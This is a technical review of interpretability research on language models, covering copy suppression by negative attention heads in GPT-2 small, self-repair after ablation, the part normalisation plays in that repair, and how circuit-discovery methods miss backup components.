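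The study also used a single model that outside researchers could not inspect. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, later reported the Hydra effect in OLMo-1B, an open model. They zeroed each layer in turn and measured how much support for the correct token rose at each later layer. Their main score, the largest average rise for any pair of layers, can show that some later layer compensates, but not what share of the lost support the network restores.

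That share probably varies a good deal between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, and removed heads that retrieve the correct name in the IOI task. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the entire loss and ended slightly above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about a quarter, leaving a loss of about 0.38. These experiments removed selected heads on a different task, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with Chinchilla's 70%, but they are a good reason not to treat 70% as typical of large models.

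## Copy suppression as the work of negative heads (2023)

McGrath and colleagues left open why late layers in Chinchilla lower the leading token's score, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why two heads in GPT-2 small lower the correct name's score. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of those two heads, 10.7 (L10H7 in their notation), on ordinary text. They concluded that it mainly stops the model from repeating words. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head lowers that token's score.

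### One sentence in three steps

McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour copy suppression and divide it into three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head writes against the token, which lowers its logit.

Without head 10.7, GPT-2 small completes "All's fair in love and" with "love" instead of "war". By layer 10, earlier components have copied "love" forward as a likely next word, so the residual stream at "and" contains a vector pointing towards "love". Head 10.7 computes its query from this stream. The query matches the key at the position of "love", so the head attends there and writes roughly the opposite of the vector that predicts "love". The head doesn't need any information about "war", because probabilities sum to 1 and lowering the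 probability of "love" raises that of "war".

To find out how typical this is, McDougall and colleagues searched OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, for the predictions that worsened most when they ablated the head. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In a sample of these, 80% were cases of copy suppression. In one example, "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", the model was inclined to repeat "Adobe" instead of writing "passwords".

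A case counted only if the same token was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. The early predictions came from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network.

Most of the head's benefit comes from its direct effect on the output. In the published version of the paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report that removing this direct effect raised the average loss on OpenWebText by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Removing only the head's effects through later components raised it by 0.0016.

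### The evidence in the weights

What a head writes and where it attends depend on separate sets of weights, so McDougall and colleagues could check the last two steps without running the model on any text. For the writing step, they multiplied the relevant matrices together:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

Here W_E turns tokens into vectors, MLP₀ is the model's first MLP layer, W_OV combines the head's value and output weights, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The product is a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each column shows how every logit would change if the head attended only to that column's token. The diagonal entry is the effect on that token's own logit.

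If the head suppresses what it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was one of the ten most negative, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

McDougall and colleagues found a similar result in real text. When the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. Sometimes the head suppressed a variant of the attended token most, such as "prison" after attending to "prisons", or "wrapping" after "Wrap". In 42% of cases the attended token was in the top ten but not first, and in 90% of these the first token was such a variant. The researchers therefore suspect that the head suppresses a word together with its variants.

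For the attention step, they computed a second table:

W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

where W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. Each row stands for a token that the model is predicting, and each column for a token that might appear earlier in the text. A high entry means that the prediction draws the head's attention to that earlier token. In 95.72% of rows, the highest entry in the whole vocabulary was for the predicted token itself.

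GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them at the output, so the head might simply match any two similar vectors, as a duplicate token head does. McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation, replacing the vector for a token the model is predicting with the vector for a token it has just read. The match became much weaker, so the head responds to predictions in particular.

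Both percentages are shares of the vocabulary under idealised conditions, where each vector carries information about a single token. They don't measure how often the head behaves this way in practice. On text where the head mattered most, replacing the real keys with idealised ones typically lowered its attention to the important tokens by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Idealised queries also lowered attention considerably in many cases.

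### Keeping only copy suppression

The next experiment measured how much of the head's real effect copy suppression accounts for. McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything else the head does. A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token, weighted by attention. The ablation restricts this sum in two ways:

- It keeps the vectors from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point, and replaces the rest with averages.
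- It reduces each remaining vector to the part that lies along that token's own unembedding direction, and keeps this part only if it lowers the token's score.

In "All's fair in love and", it keeps the vector from "love" and reduces it to a push against "love".

To score the result, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when the two are identical:

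effect explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_full

D_full is the average divergence from the intact model's predictions after mean-ablating everything the head writes directly to the output. D_restricted is the average divergence when the ablation leaves copy suppression in place. If D_full were 0.100 and D_restricted were 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the head's direct effect.

Restricting both which tokens could contribute and what the head could write preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, or 88.1% for the 1% of predictions that the head affected most. Restricting only the tokens preserved 95.2%, while restricting only what the head could write preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from restricting what the head could write.

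However, the ablation keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens it retains, so it gives little evidence about how the head arrives at those weights. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated attention from the unembedding directions of the predicted tokens alone, they recovered only 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token raised this to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head attended mainly to a capitalised word. The researchers think these cases are still copy suppression, which their approximation of the attention failed to detect.

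Head 10.7's 76.9% was the highest score on this test, but many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50%. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a head performs copy suppression. The case for 10.7 is stronger because its weights also support that interpretation.

Copy suppression explained 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when the researchers counted rises and falls in the loss on individual predictions without letting them cancel. The account also does not predict exactly when the head will suppress a token, or by how much.

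### Why suppression can lower the loss

Suppressing a copied word helps when earlier layers have overestimated its probability. If they give "love" a probability of 60% and the head lowers the word's logit by 1, that probability falls to about 36% and every other word becomes about 1.6 times as likely. The training loss then falls by 0.48 if another word comes next and rises by 0.52 if "love" does. The head therefore lowers the average loss only if "love" is right less than about 48% of the time. If the original 60% was accurate, suppression raises the average loss. On IOI sentences the copied name is nearly always right, so the head nearly always raises the loss.

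Head 10.7 improves predictions on average, but McDougall and colleagues found that in ordinary text it worsened almost as many predictions as it improved. Heads that aren't negative also do harm, since most heads in the last three layers directly harmed more than a quarter of predictions.

They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Their overconfidence score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for one that is always certain regardless of whether it is right. Most heads raised this score, while 10.7 lowered it more than any other head. It also made the model's predictions more spread out, where most heads concentrate them. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, and head 8.10 showed weaker effects of the same kind. (The paper also states that removing 10.7 makes the model underconfident, but this is the reverse of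 what the measurements imply and is probably a slip.)

These results support Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging as a description of the trained model. They don't establish why training produced the head. McDougall and colleagues proposed three explanations:

- The head corrects overconfidence in general.
- Early heads learn to copy words indiscriminately, because most words become more likely once they have appeared, and the negative head corrects this.
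- Using one matrix for both input and output biases the model towards predicting the token it has just read, and the head counteracts that bias.

The third explanation is at best incomplete, because the Pythia models use separate matrices and still contain suppressing heads. All three explanations predict the exceptions among function words, so those exceptions don't favor any one of them. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) complicates the second explanation. It found a suppressing head in small networks that sort lists, where the head slightly adjusted the output of a copying head. The two heads worked in parallel, so the suppressing head could not detect and correct what the other had copied.

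McDougall and colleagues suggested checking saved copies of a model from different points in training to see whether suppression develops alongside copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) later ran a similar test on three Pythia models using the IOI task. Early in training, all three models predicted the repeated name, "John", over the correct one. At worst, the 160-million-parameter model picked the correct name of the two only 31.7% of the time. This was partly because some heads copied "John" to the output.

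The head that most strongly suppresses "John" in the finished model was almost inactive at that point, giving the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, when performance was recovering, it gave that token 85%. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model, which closed 35% of the gap in logit difference between the early and finished models. The same change closed 68% and 41% of the gap in the two larger models.

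Copying develops before suppression, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct indiscriminate copying. But Dahiya and Blondin selected a head that improves performance by suppressing the wrong name, unlike head 10.7 on the same task. They also don't know why copying develops first, or whether suppression depends on it.

### Anti-induction and false statements

If copy suppression is a general behaviour, it should explain results on tasks that seem unrelated to names. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described anti-induction heads, which lower the score of the token that induction heads predict. Copy suppression explains this without a separate mechanism, because the induction heads' prediction causes a later head to attend to that token and suppress it.

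To test the connection, McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on IOI sentences and on repeated sequences of random tokens. Among heads that suppressed the correct answer on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked highest on each. This explains why Wang and colleagues saw the negative name movers suppress the correct token on repeated random sequences. A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks might have thought the head was specialized for that task.

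The same two heads also appear in work on how models handle false statements, where suppression helps the model answer correctly. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer over the true one on 96% of 10,000 prompts. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attended to the false answer and lowered its score, together supplying about 70% of the attention heads' total opposition to it. Ablating both cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share to about 50%. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed that the heads favouring the true answer work by lowering the false token's score.

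These heads suppress copied answers whether or not they are true, as copy suppression predicts. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by putting the true answer in the first sentence instead of a false one. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have made little difference, but GPT-2 small's share of correct answers fell below 90% when the attention was multiplied by five and below 70% when it was multiplied by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, often answering "the" or "also".

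### Head 11.10 and other models

Head 11.10 comes one layer after 10.7 and performs the same kind of suppression. When 10.7 suppresses a token, it weakens the prediction that 11.10 responds to. If researchers ablate 10.7, the prediction reaches 11.10 at full strength and 11.10 suppresses it more. Head 11.10 therefore acts as a backup for 10.7, and the effect of ablating 10.7 understates how much suppression it was providing.

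McDougall and colleagues checked this by separating the routes from head 10.7 to the output. Removing all of the head's indirect effects raised the loss by 0.0016, but by only 0.0008 when they left the route through head 11.10 intact. That later head therefore accounted for about half of the indirect effect on loss.

The test of whether a prediction draws attention to its earlier occurrence was repeated on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that showed this effect most strongly were among the three that most opposed the correct name on IOI. The Pythia models contain weaker examples. These models were trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for suppressing heads to form.

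The published version extends the search to two Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both have heads that suppress copied tokens in ordinary text, but each head's direct effect is much smaller, perhaps because larger models distribute suppression across more heads. On IOI, the researchers found no clear division between heads that support the correct name and heads that oppose it, so the division in GPT-2 small may not reflect how larger models do the task.

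### Negative heads and self-repair

Copy suppression explains why the negative heads weaken when researchers remove the name movers. In the intact model, the name movers predict "Mary", which leads the negative heads to attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Without the name movers, this prediction is much weaker, so the negative heads have less to suppress.

McDougall and colleagues tested the link by replacing only the name movers' input to the negative heads with values from sentences with three unrelated names. Before the change, both negative heads attended more to "Mary" than to the first "John". Afterwards, the average difference in attention fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, so the name movers had caused nearly all of the preference.

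To find out how much of the self-repair this explains, they ablated the name movers and measured how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference changed. If component c contributes x_c before the ablation and y_c after it, its share of self-repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i)

where the sum covers all the later components. The two negative heads together had a share of 39%. This is a share of the later components' total response, which is different from the share of the lost score that the model recovers. In the researchers' view, it is almost entirely copy suppression, given how strongly the name movers control the two heads' attention.

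Like the earlier negative head, the two heads already oppose the answer in the intact model, so nothing has to switch on when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues later reported that seven heads oppose the answer in the intact model on the same task.

Under the simplest version of this account, a negative head with nothing to suppress should contribute about 0, but Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 supported the correct name after the knockout. This would make sense if the head then suppressed "John" more than "Mary", but the three-name test showed no such preference.

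### How backup heads differ

Much of the remaining self-repair comes from backup heads, which respond to the name movers in the opposite way:

| Type of head | When the name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its score | Attends less, so suppresses less |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its score | Attends more, so copies more |

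A backup head is able to copy "Mary" all along, but in the intact model the name movers' output steers its attention elsewhere.

The weights again provide evidence. McDougall and colleagues combined the weights that determine what a name mover writes with the weights that determine where a later head attends. For each of 141 names that the name mover might copy, they ranked how strongly its output would draw the later head's attention to that same name among the 141. A median rank of 1 means that the later head attends most to the copied name, and a median rank of 141 means that it attends least to it.

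Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had a median rank of 1 for every name mover in an earlier layer. Backup head 11.2 had a rank of 141 for all three name movers, and backups 10.2 and 10.10 had ranks between 136 and 139 for the two in layer 9. The pattern was less clear for some other backups, such as head 10.1, which had ranks of 86 and 128. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 come too early in the network to receive the name movers' output, so this mechanism can't apply to them.

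The obvious candidate for the signal that controls the backup heads is the part of the name movers' output that predicts "Mary", meaning the part that points in the unembedding direction for "Mary". McDougall and colleagues tested this by splitting the output into that part and a perpendicular part. They then removed the part that predicts "Mary" from the input to the later heads' queries, while holding normalisation fixed. They also edited the output of head 10.7 so that its interaction with head 11.10 would not distort the result.

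Removing the prediction hardly changed most of the backups' support for "Mary", which should have risen if they were responding to the prediction. In a related test, the researchers added increasing amounts of head 9.9's output to the later heads' queries. More of the "Mary" direction made the negative heads attend to "Mary" more, but it didn't consistently make the backups attend to it less. Whatever inhibits the backups must lie mostly in the perpendicular part of the name movers' output.

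Even the negative heads use some of this other information. McDougall and colleagues broke down the difference between 10.7's attention scores for the two names,

Δs = qᵀ · W_QK · (k_Mary − k_John)

where q is the head's query at the last word and the two k vectors are its keys at "Mary" and at the first "John". Because q is a sum of contributions from earlier components, so is Δs, and the largest terms came from name movers 9.9 and 9.6. Within each, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more than the part that predicts "Mary". A prediction in the residual stream is therefore enough to make a negative head attend to a name, but it isn't all the head uses. McDougall and colleagues could not determine what the perpendicular part represents.

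## Self-repair measured on ordinary text (2024)

Until 2024, the evidence for self-repair came from narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda tested whether it also occurs on ordinary text, and whether removing a single head is enough to cause it. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was much less regular than earlier results suggested.

Some of the self-repair came from the final normalisation step, which can offset part of the loss from removing a head even if no other component responds.

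### One head at a time

The main experiment used Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, and 1 million tokens of The Pile, the dataset its developers trained it on. For every token, Rushing and Nanda recorded each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then resample-ablated the heads one at a time, using outputs from unrelated text, and recorded the new logit. In symbols, their measure is

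self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. A head's output on unrelated text rarely supports the token in question, so the ablation usually reduces the direct effect to about zero. Like McGrath and colleagues, they measured logits relative to the average of the whole vocabulary.

For many heads in Pythia-1B, removing the head lowered the logit by less, on average, than the head's direct effect. Some of these heads were in the last layer, which is odd. Each layer's attention heads and MLP work in parallel on the same input in this model, so no later head or neuron could respond to the removal of a last-layer head.

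A head typically has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens is a poor measure of self-repair on the tokens where the head matters most. For example, if a head contributes 0.01 to a logit and removing it happens to raise the logit by 0.05 through some other route, the formula gives a self-repair of 0.06. That is six times the head's direct effect, even though the effect was too small to need much repair.

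Rushing and Nanda therefore scored each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest (20,000 tokens per head in Pythia-1B). On these tokens, many later-layer heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair. The amount differed considerably between heads, even within a layer.

### Incomplete and irregular repair

The repair was usually incomplete. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head that showed self-repair, the correct token's logit still fell by a small but noticeable amount on average.

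Incomplete repair is somewhat reassuring for researchers who use ablation to find circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head usually stands out even if changes in later layers hide much of its effect. The risk of error is greater for heads near the cut-off, which researchers may wrongly include or leave out if some heads are repaired more than others. Repair can also be complete on a narrow task, even if it is incomplete on average across ordinary text.

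The repair also varied from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual results for four heads in Pythia-410M, using 5,000 tokens for each. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, but the points were widely scattered. The later changes restored almost nothing on some tokens and overcompensated on others, where removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit. For example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a self-repair of 0.7 would raise the logit by 0.2.

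For the other two heads, the size of the direct effect did not clearly predict how much the logit changed. One of these, head 14 in layer 20, often had a large direct effect, so Rushing and Nanda suspect that its removal is almost fully repaired.

McGrath and colleagues had found a similarly weak relationship when they removed whole layers from Chinchilla. Smaller ablations did not give cleaner results, though Rushing and Nanda had expected them to because they thought removing a whole layer might be too drastic. They consider a simple rule such as "70% of every late head's direct effect is restored" clearly false, and think self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

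The formula also measures only how far the network makes up for the loss of a head's direct effect on the output. It is therefore of little use for studying heads that affect the output mainly through later components, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit.

### How normalisation repairs a loss

Normalization explains the repair of last-layer heads. The model divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to its length, or norm. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number, which amplifies it.

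Suppose that a head contributes 4 to the correct token's score before normalisation and all other components together contribute 16. If the norm is 10, the logit is 20/10 = 2.0 and the head's direct effect is 0.4. Removing the head would lower the logit to 1.6 if the norm stayed at 10. If the norm falls to 9, the logit is 16/9, or about 1.78. The logit then drops by 0.22 instead of 0.40, so 44% of the loss has been repaired even though the other components' outputs are unchanged.

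Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head whose removal affects nothing but the final stream:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Here S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. The first term is the boost to the original logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, which the smaller factor also magnifies. In the example, S/S′ is 10/9, so the terms are +0.22 and −0.44, and the total change is −0.22. The boost matters because the whole logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution to it.

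The result is sensitive to how far the norm falls:

| Norm after removal | Logit | Share of the loss repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 0% |
| 9.5 | 1.68 | 21% |
| 9 | 1.78 | 44% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 7.5 | 2.13 | 133% |

Rushing and Nanda say a fall of around 5%, as in the second row, is realistic for a head in the last layer. Even smaller changes can matter, because the logits of two tokens can differ by 10 or more, and a ratio S/S′ of only 1.02 widens a gap of 10 by 0.2. For comparison, Rushing and Nanda consider a head's direct effect large in many models once it exceeds 1.

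They attribute the shorter stream to components often writing in similar directions. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the total, and substituting an output from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. Scoring heads on their top 2% of tokens probably strengthens this effect, because when one head strongly predicts the correct token, others are likely to be predicting it too.

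This kind of repair can't restore lost information. Leaving aside the constant term in each logit, normalisation multiplies the scores of all tokens by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. If the remaining components contribute 16 to the correct name, "Mary", and 18 to "John", then "John" scores higher whether the model divides by 10 or by 9. Dividing by 9 instead of 10 widens the gap from 0.2 to about 0.22.

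To check that the norm falls, Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and compared the normalisation factors on its top 2% of tokens. The factor fell on about 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Only normalisation could have caused this, because Pythia-160M also runs attention and MLP layers in parallel. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three kinds of ablation changed the factor by similar amounts.

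Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves. The normalisation result made them more cautious, because it shows that an ablation can produce apparent repair as a side effect of the network's architecture. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalisation factor at its original value during an ablation.

### Estimates of normalisation's share

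To measure how much normalisation contributes to self-repair, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, using the original normalisation factor. They attributed the remaining self-repair to normalisation. In their introduction, they say normalisation accounts for "possibly 30%" of self-repair.

However, the calculation behind this figure gives a share of the removed head's direct effect rather than a share of the repair. If a head has a direct effect of 1, and normalisation restores 0.3 while later components together restore another 0.3, normalisation has restored 30% of the direct effect but accounts for 50% of the repair.

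The figure also depends on how Rushing and Nanda handled extreme values. They calculated a percentage for each token, counted negative values as 0% and values above 100% as 100%, and then averaged. If normalisation restored the whole direct effect on one token and doubled the loss of direct effect on the next, the average without these limits would be 0%, but this method would give 50%. They note that the result could partly reflect a minority of tokens, around 30%, on which normalisation restores more than the whole direct effect. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

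Gong and colleagues tested normalisation more directly in July 2026. They zeroed the three name movers in GPT-2 small and measured how much this increased the effect of removing each remaining head, an increase they call conditional growth. They then repeated the test with the normalisation factors throughout the network fixed at their original values. The eight known backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so most of their response did not depend on changes in normalisation. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero.

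This measure uses squared changes in the output, which makes the effect of rescaling look larger. If a head had no effect before the name movers were removed, keeping 81% of the growth means keeping about 90% of the size of its effect.

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues reported a much smaller share on a task where models judge whether a statement is true or false. They took one or two neurons that carried much of the answer and, rather than deleting them, moved their activations towards the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer, in some tests well beyond those values. They then measured how the contributions of later neurons changed.

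For one later neuron in each of three models, rescaling by normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron's contribution, and at most 0.6% when the swapped value was one that the other statement actually produced. In half of the tabulated cases, rescaling would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. All three neurons also went from opposing the correct answer to supporting it when the swap was strong enough. Rescaling can't cause this reversal, because multiplying a negative contribution by a positive factor leaves it negative.

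The difference between deleting and swapping is important here. If h is the stream and d is the change an experimenter makes to it, the new length is given by

‖h + d‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·d + ‖d‖²

Deleting an output that points the same way as the stream makes the middle term negative, so the stream usually gets shorter. A swap towards the opposite answer also makes this term negative, but a strong swap adds a large new output, and the last term grows with the square of that output's size, so the stream can get longer. In the Qwen model, the strongest swap lengthened the stream so much on true statements that normalisation weakened every contribution by 11%. Ahmad and colleagues therefore say that their result does not carry over to deletion, where they still recommend fixing the normalisation factor.

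Gupta and colleagues deleted increasing numbers of retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and normalisation never restored more than 0.21 logits. With ten heads deleted, the total repair was 0.97 logits, so normalisation supplied at most about 22% of it. Beyond about 140 heads, normalisation made the loss slightly worse.

| Study | Intervention | Measure | Part due to normalisation |
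|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resampling one head | Share of the head's direct effect, limited to 0–100% per token | About 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | Zeroing three name movers | Share of the backup heads' conditional growth | About 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swapping the values of one or two neurons | Share of the change in a later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Removing ten retrieval heads | Share of the total repair | At most about 22% |

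These percentages are shares of different things, so they don't contradict one another. Normalisation's share of the repair also depends on where the removed component is. When researchers remove a last-layer head from a Pythia model with parallel layers, normalisation accounts for all of the repair, because nothing else can respond. Removing an earlier head lets later heads and neurons respond too, so normalisation's share can be much smaller. There is therefore no reason to expect one percentage to hold across all heads or models.

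### Neurons that erase a head's output

Later MLP layers account for some of the remaining self-repair. Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible for the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had found in Chinchilla's late MLP layers.

Rushing and Nanda use "erasure" only when a later component opposes an earlier one because of what the earlier one wrote. Removing the earlier component then weakens the opposition, which they call "anti-erasure". If a third component causes both the support and the opposition, removing the supporting component leaves the opposition in place, and there is no repair.

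In their first test, they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens where that layer repaired the most. For each of these tokens, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit rose most. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering that logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards.

The MLP layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token on these same examples, so its total hid the neurons that opposed that token, just as an attention layer's total can hide a negative head. But the method selects the neurons with the largest rise, which favours those that started low, so it can't show how common erasure is across the whole layer.

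Rushing and Nanda next measured how much single neurons can repair. They chose one late head in each of four models and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the one that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of these tokens. In many cases across the four models, a few top neurons together repaired roughly as much as the whole layer, though Rushing and Nanda describe this as an informal observation.

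In the two smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 small, the neurons that repaired the most had typically been opposing the correct token. In Llama-7B, this was true only of the top neuron, so the rest of that model's repair can't simply be attributed to erasure.

A few neurons can match the final layer's total repair even though many others also respond. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons barely change, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel out. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired the most accounted for only about half of all the change in the layer, counting both rises and falls.

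Different neurons do the repairing on different prompts. For the Pythia-160M head, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired the most on each token. No neuron made the list on more than 16% of tokens. Some neurons still appeared far more often than chance, since if the ten were picked at random from the layer's 3,072 neurons, each neuron would appear on about 0.3% of tokens.

A likely reason is that each neuron opposes only certain words. Other researchers had found "suppression neurons", which lower the probability of a group of related tokens. If erasure neurons are of this kind, which ones respond to a head's removal will depend on the word the head was predicting. This would also fit Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that the same neurons often repair repeatedly within one prompt. They did not test this explanation. They also suggest that some repair may come from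 later layers continually refining the model's prediction, which is called iterative inference.

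## How circuit discovery misses backups and how they can be found (2024 to 2026)

When either of two components can supply the answer, corrupting just one changes nothing, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. Most automated methods for finding circuits only corrupt parts of an intact run, so they are likely to miss backups.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe a circuit as a combination of three types of logic gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component has an effect only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately and the contributions add up. With two inputs, the gates give these outputs:

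| Gate | Both inputs intact | One corrupted | Both corrupted | Effect of corrupting one | Effect of restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns correspond to noising and denoising. Chen and colleagues run both searches and compare the results. A connection that only noising detects is an input to an AND gate, one that only denoising detects is an input to an OR gate, and one that both detect is an input to an ADDER gate. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function.

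The comparison works only if both searches are equally strict. If one keeps more connections than the other, some ADDER inputs will appear in only one list and look like parts of an AND or OR gate.

The search method determines how much of an OR gate a noising search misses. A greedy search tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those that seem not to matter. It removes A because B still works, then keeps B because A is gone, so it recovers half the gate. A method that estimates every connection's importance from the intact run gives both A and B a score of zero, so it misses the whole gate.

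A circuit can leave out one input of an OR gate and still be faithful. Suppose a network adds the output of an AND gate with inputs A₁ and A₂ to the output of an OR gate with inputs A₃ and A₄. The circuit A₁, A₂, A₃ reproduces the full output, so a researcher who wants the smallest faithful circuit has a reason to drop A₄. Chen and colleagues use a simpler criterion for completeness than Wang and colleagues do. They remove the circuit from the model and measure how much performance drops. By that measure, the smallest complete set is A₁, A₃, A₄, because the OR gate's output disappears only when both of its inputs are removed.

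Small differences in a search can determine which half of an OR gate it keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers ran a greedy search on a copying task in five Pythia models, using common tokens in some runs and rare tokens in others. The 75 circuits they extracted seemed specialised for token frequency, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same conditions gave different circuits. The researchers argue that pruning keeps some redundant routes and removes others, and that slight differences in the input determine which ones remain.

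Real heads fit the gates only approximately. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the IOI logit difference by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the eleven single-head effects. The two groups therefore act roughly like inputs to an OR gate, although each has some effect alone and about half of the original 2.57 remains after removing both. A negative head fits none of the three gates, because removing it raises the output.

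### When gradients miss a component

Testing components one at a time is also slow. A single prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, and patching each would take a separate forward pass. Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

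The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. The estimate assumes that this rate is constant from the activation's clean value to its corrupted one.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two situations in *AtP\** where this assumption hides important components. In one, an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token. A slight change to the head's query then barely moves the attention, so the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the query completely may still move the attention elsewhere. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the network.

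The other situation arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 2.0 and later layers respond with −1.8, its total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the later response by 10%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Self-repair produces this kind of cancellation, so gradient estimates are especially likely to be wrong for a primary component with good backups.

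Kramár and colleagues' remedy for cancellation, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer. It then averages the sizes of the estimates, ignoring their signs:

score = (|I₁| + |I₂| + … + |I_L|) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of layers and I₁ is the estimate with layer 1 blocked. Suppose that the model in the example has 12 layers and that the whole opposing response comes from one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten gives 0.02 as before. The score is then 2.2/11 = 0.2. It happens to equal the true effect here only because of the numbers chosen, but any large term in the sum is enough to stop the head from disappearing.

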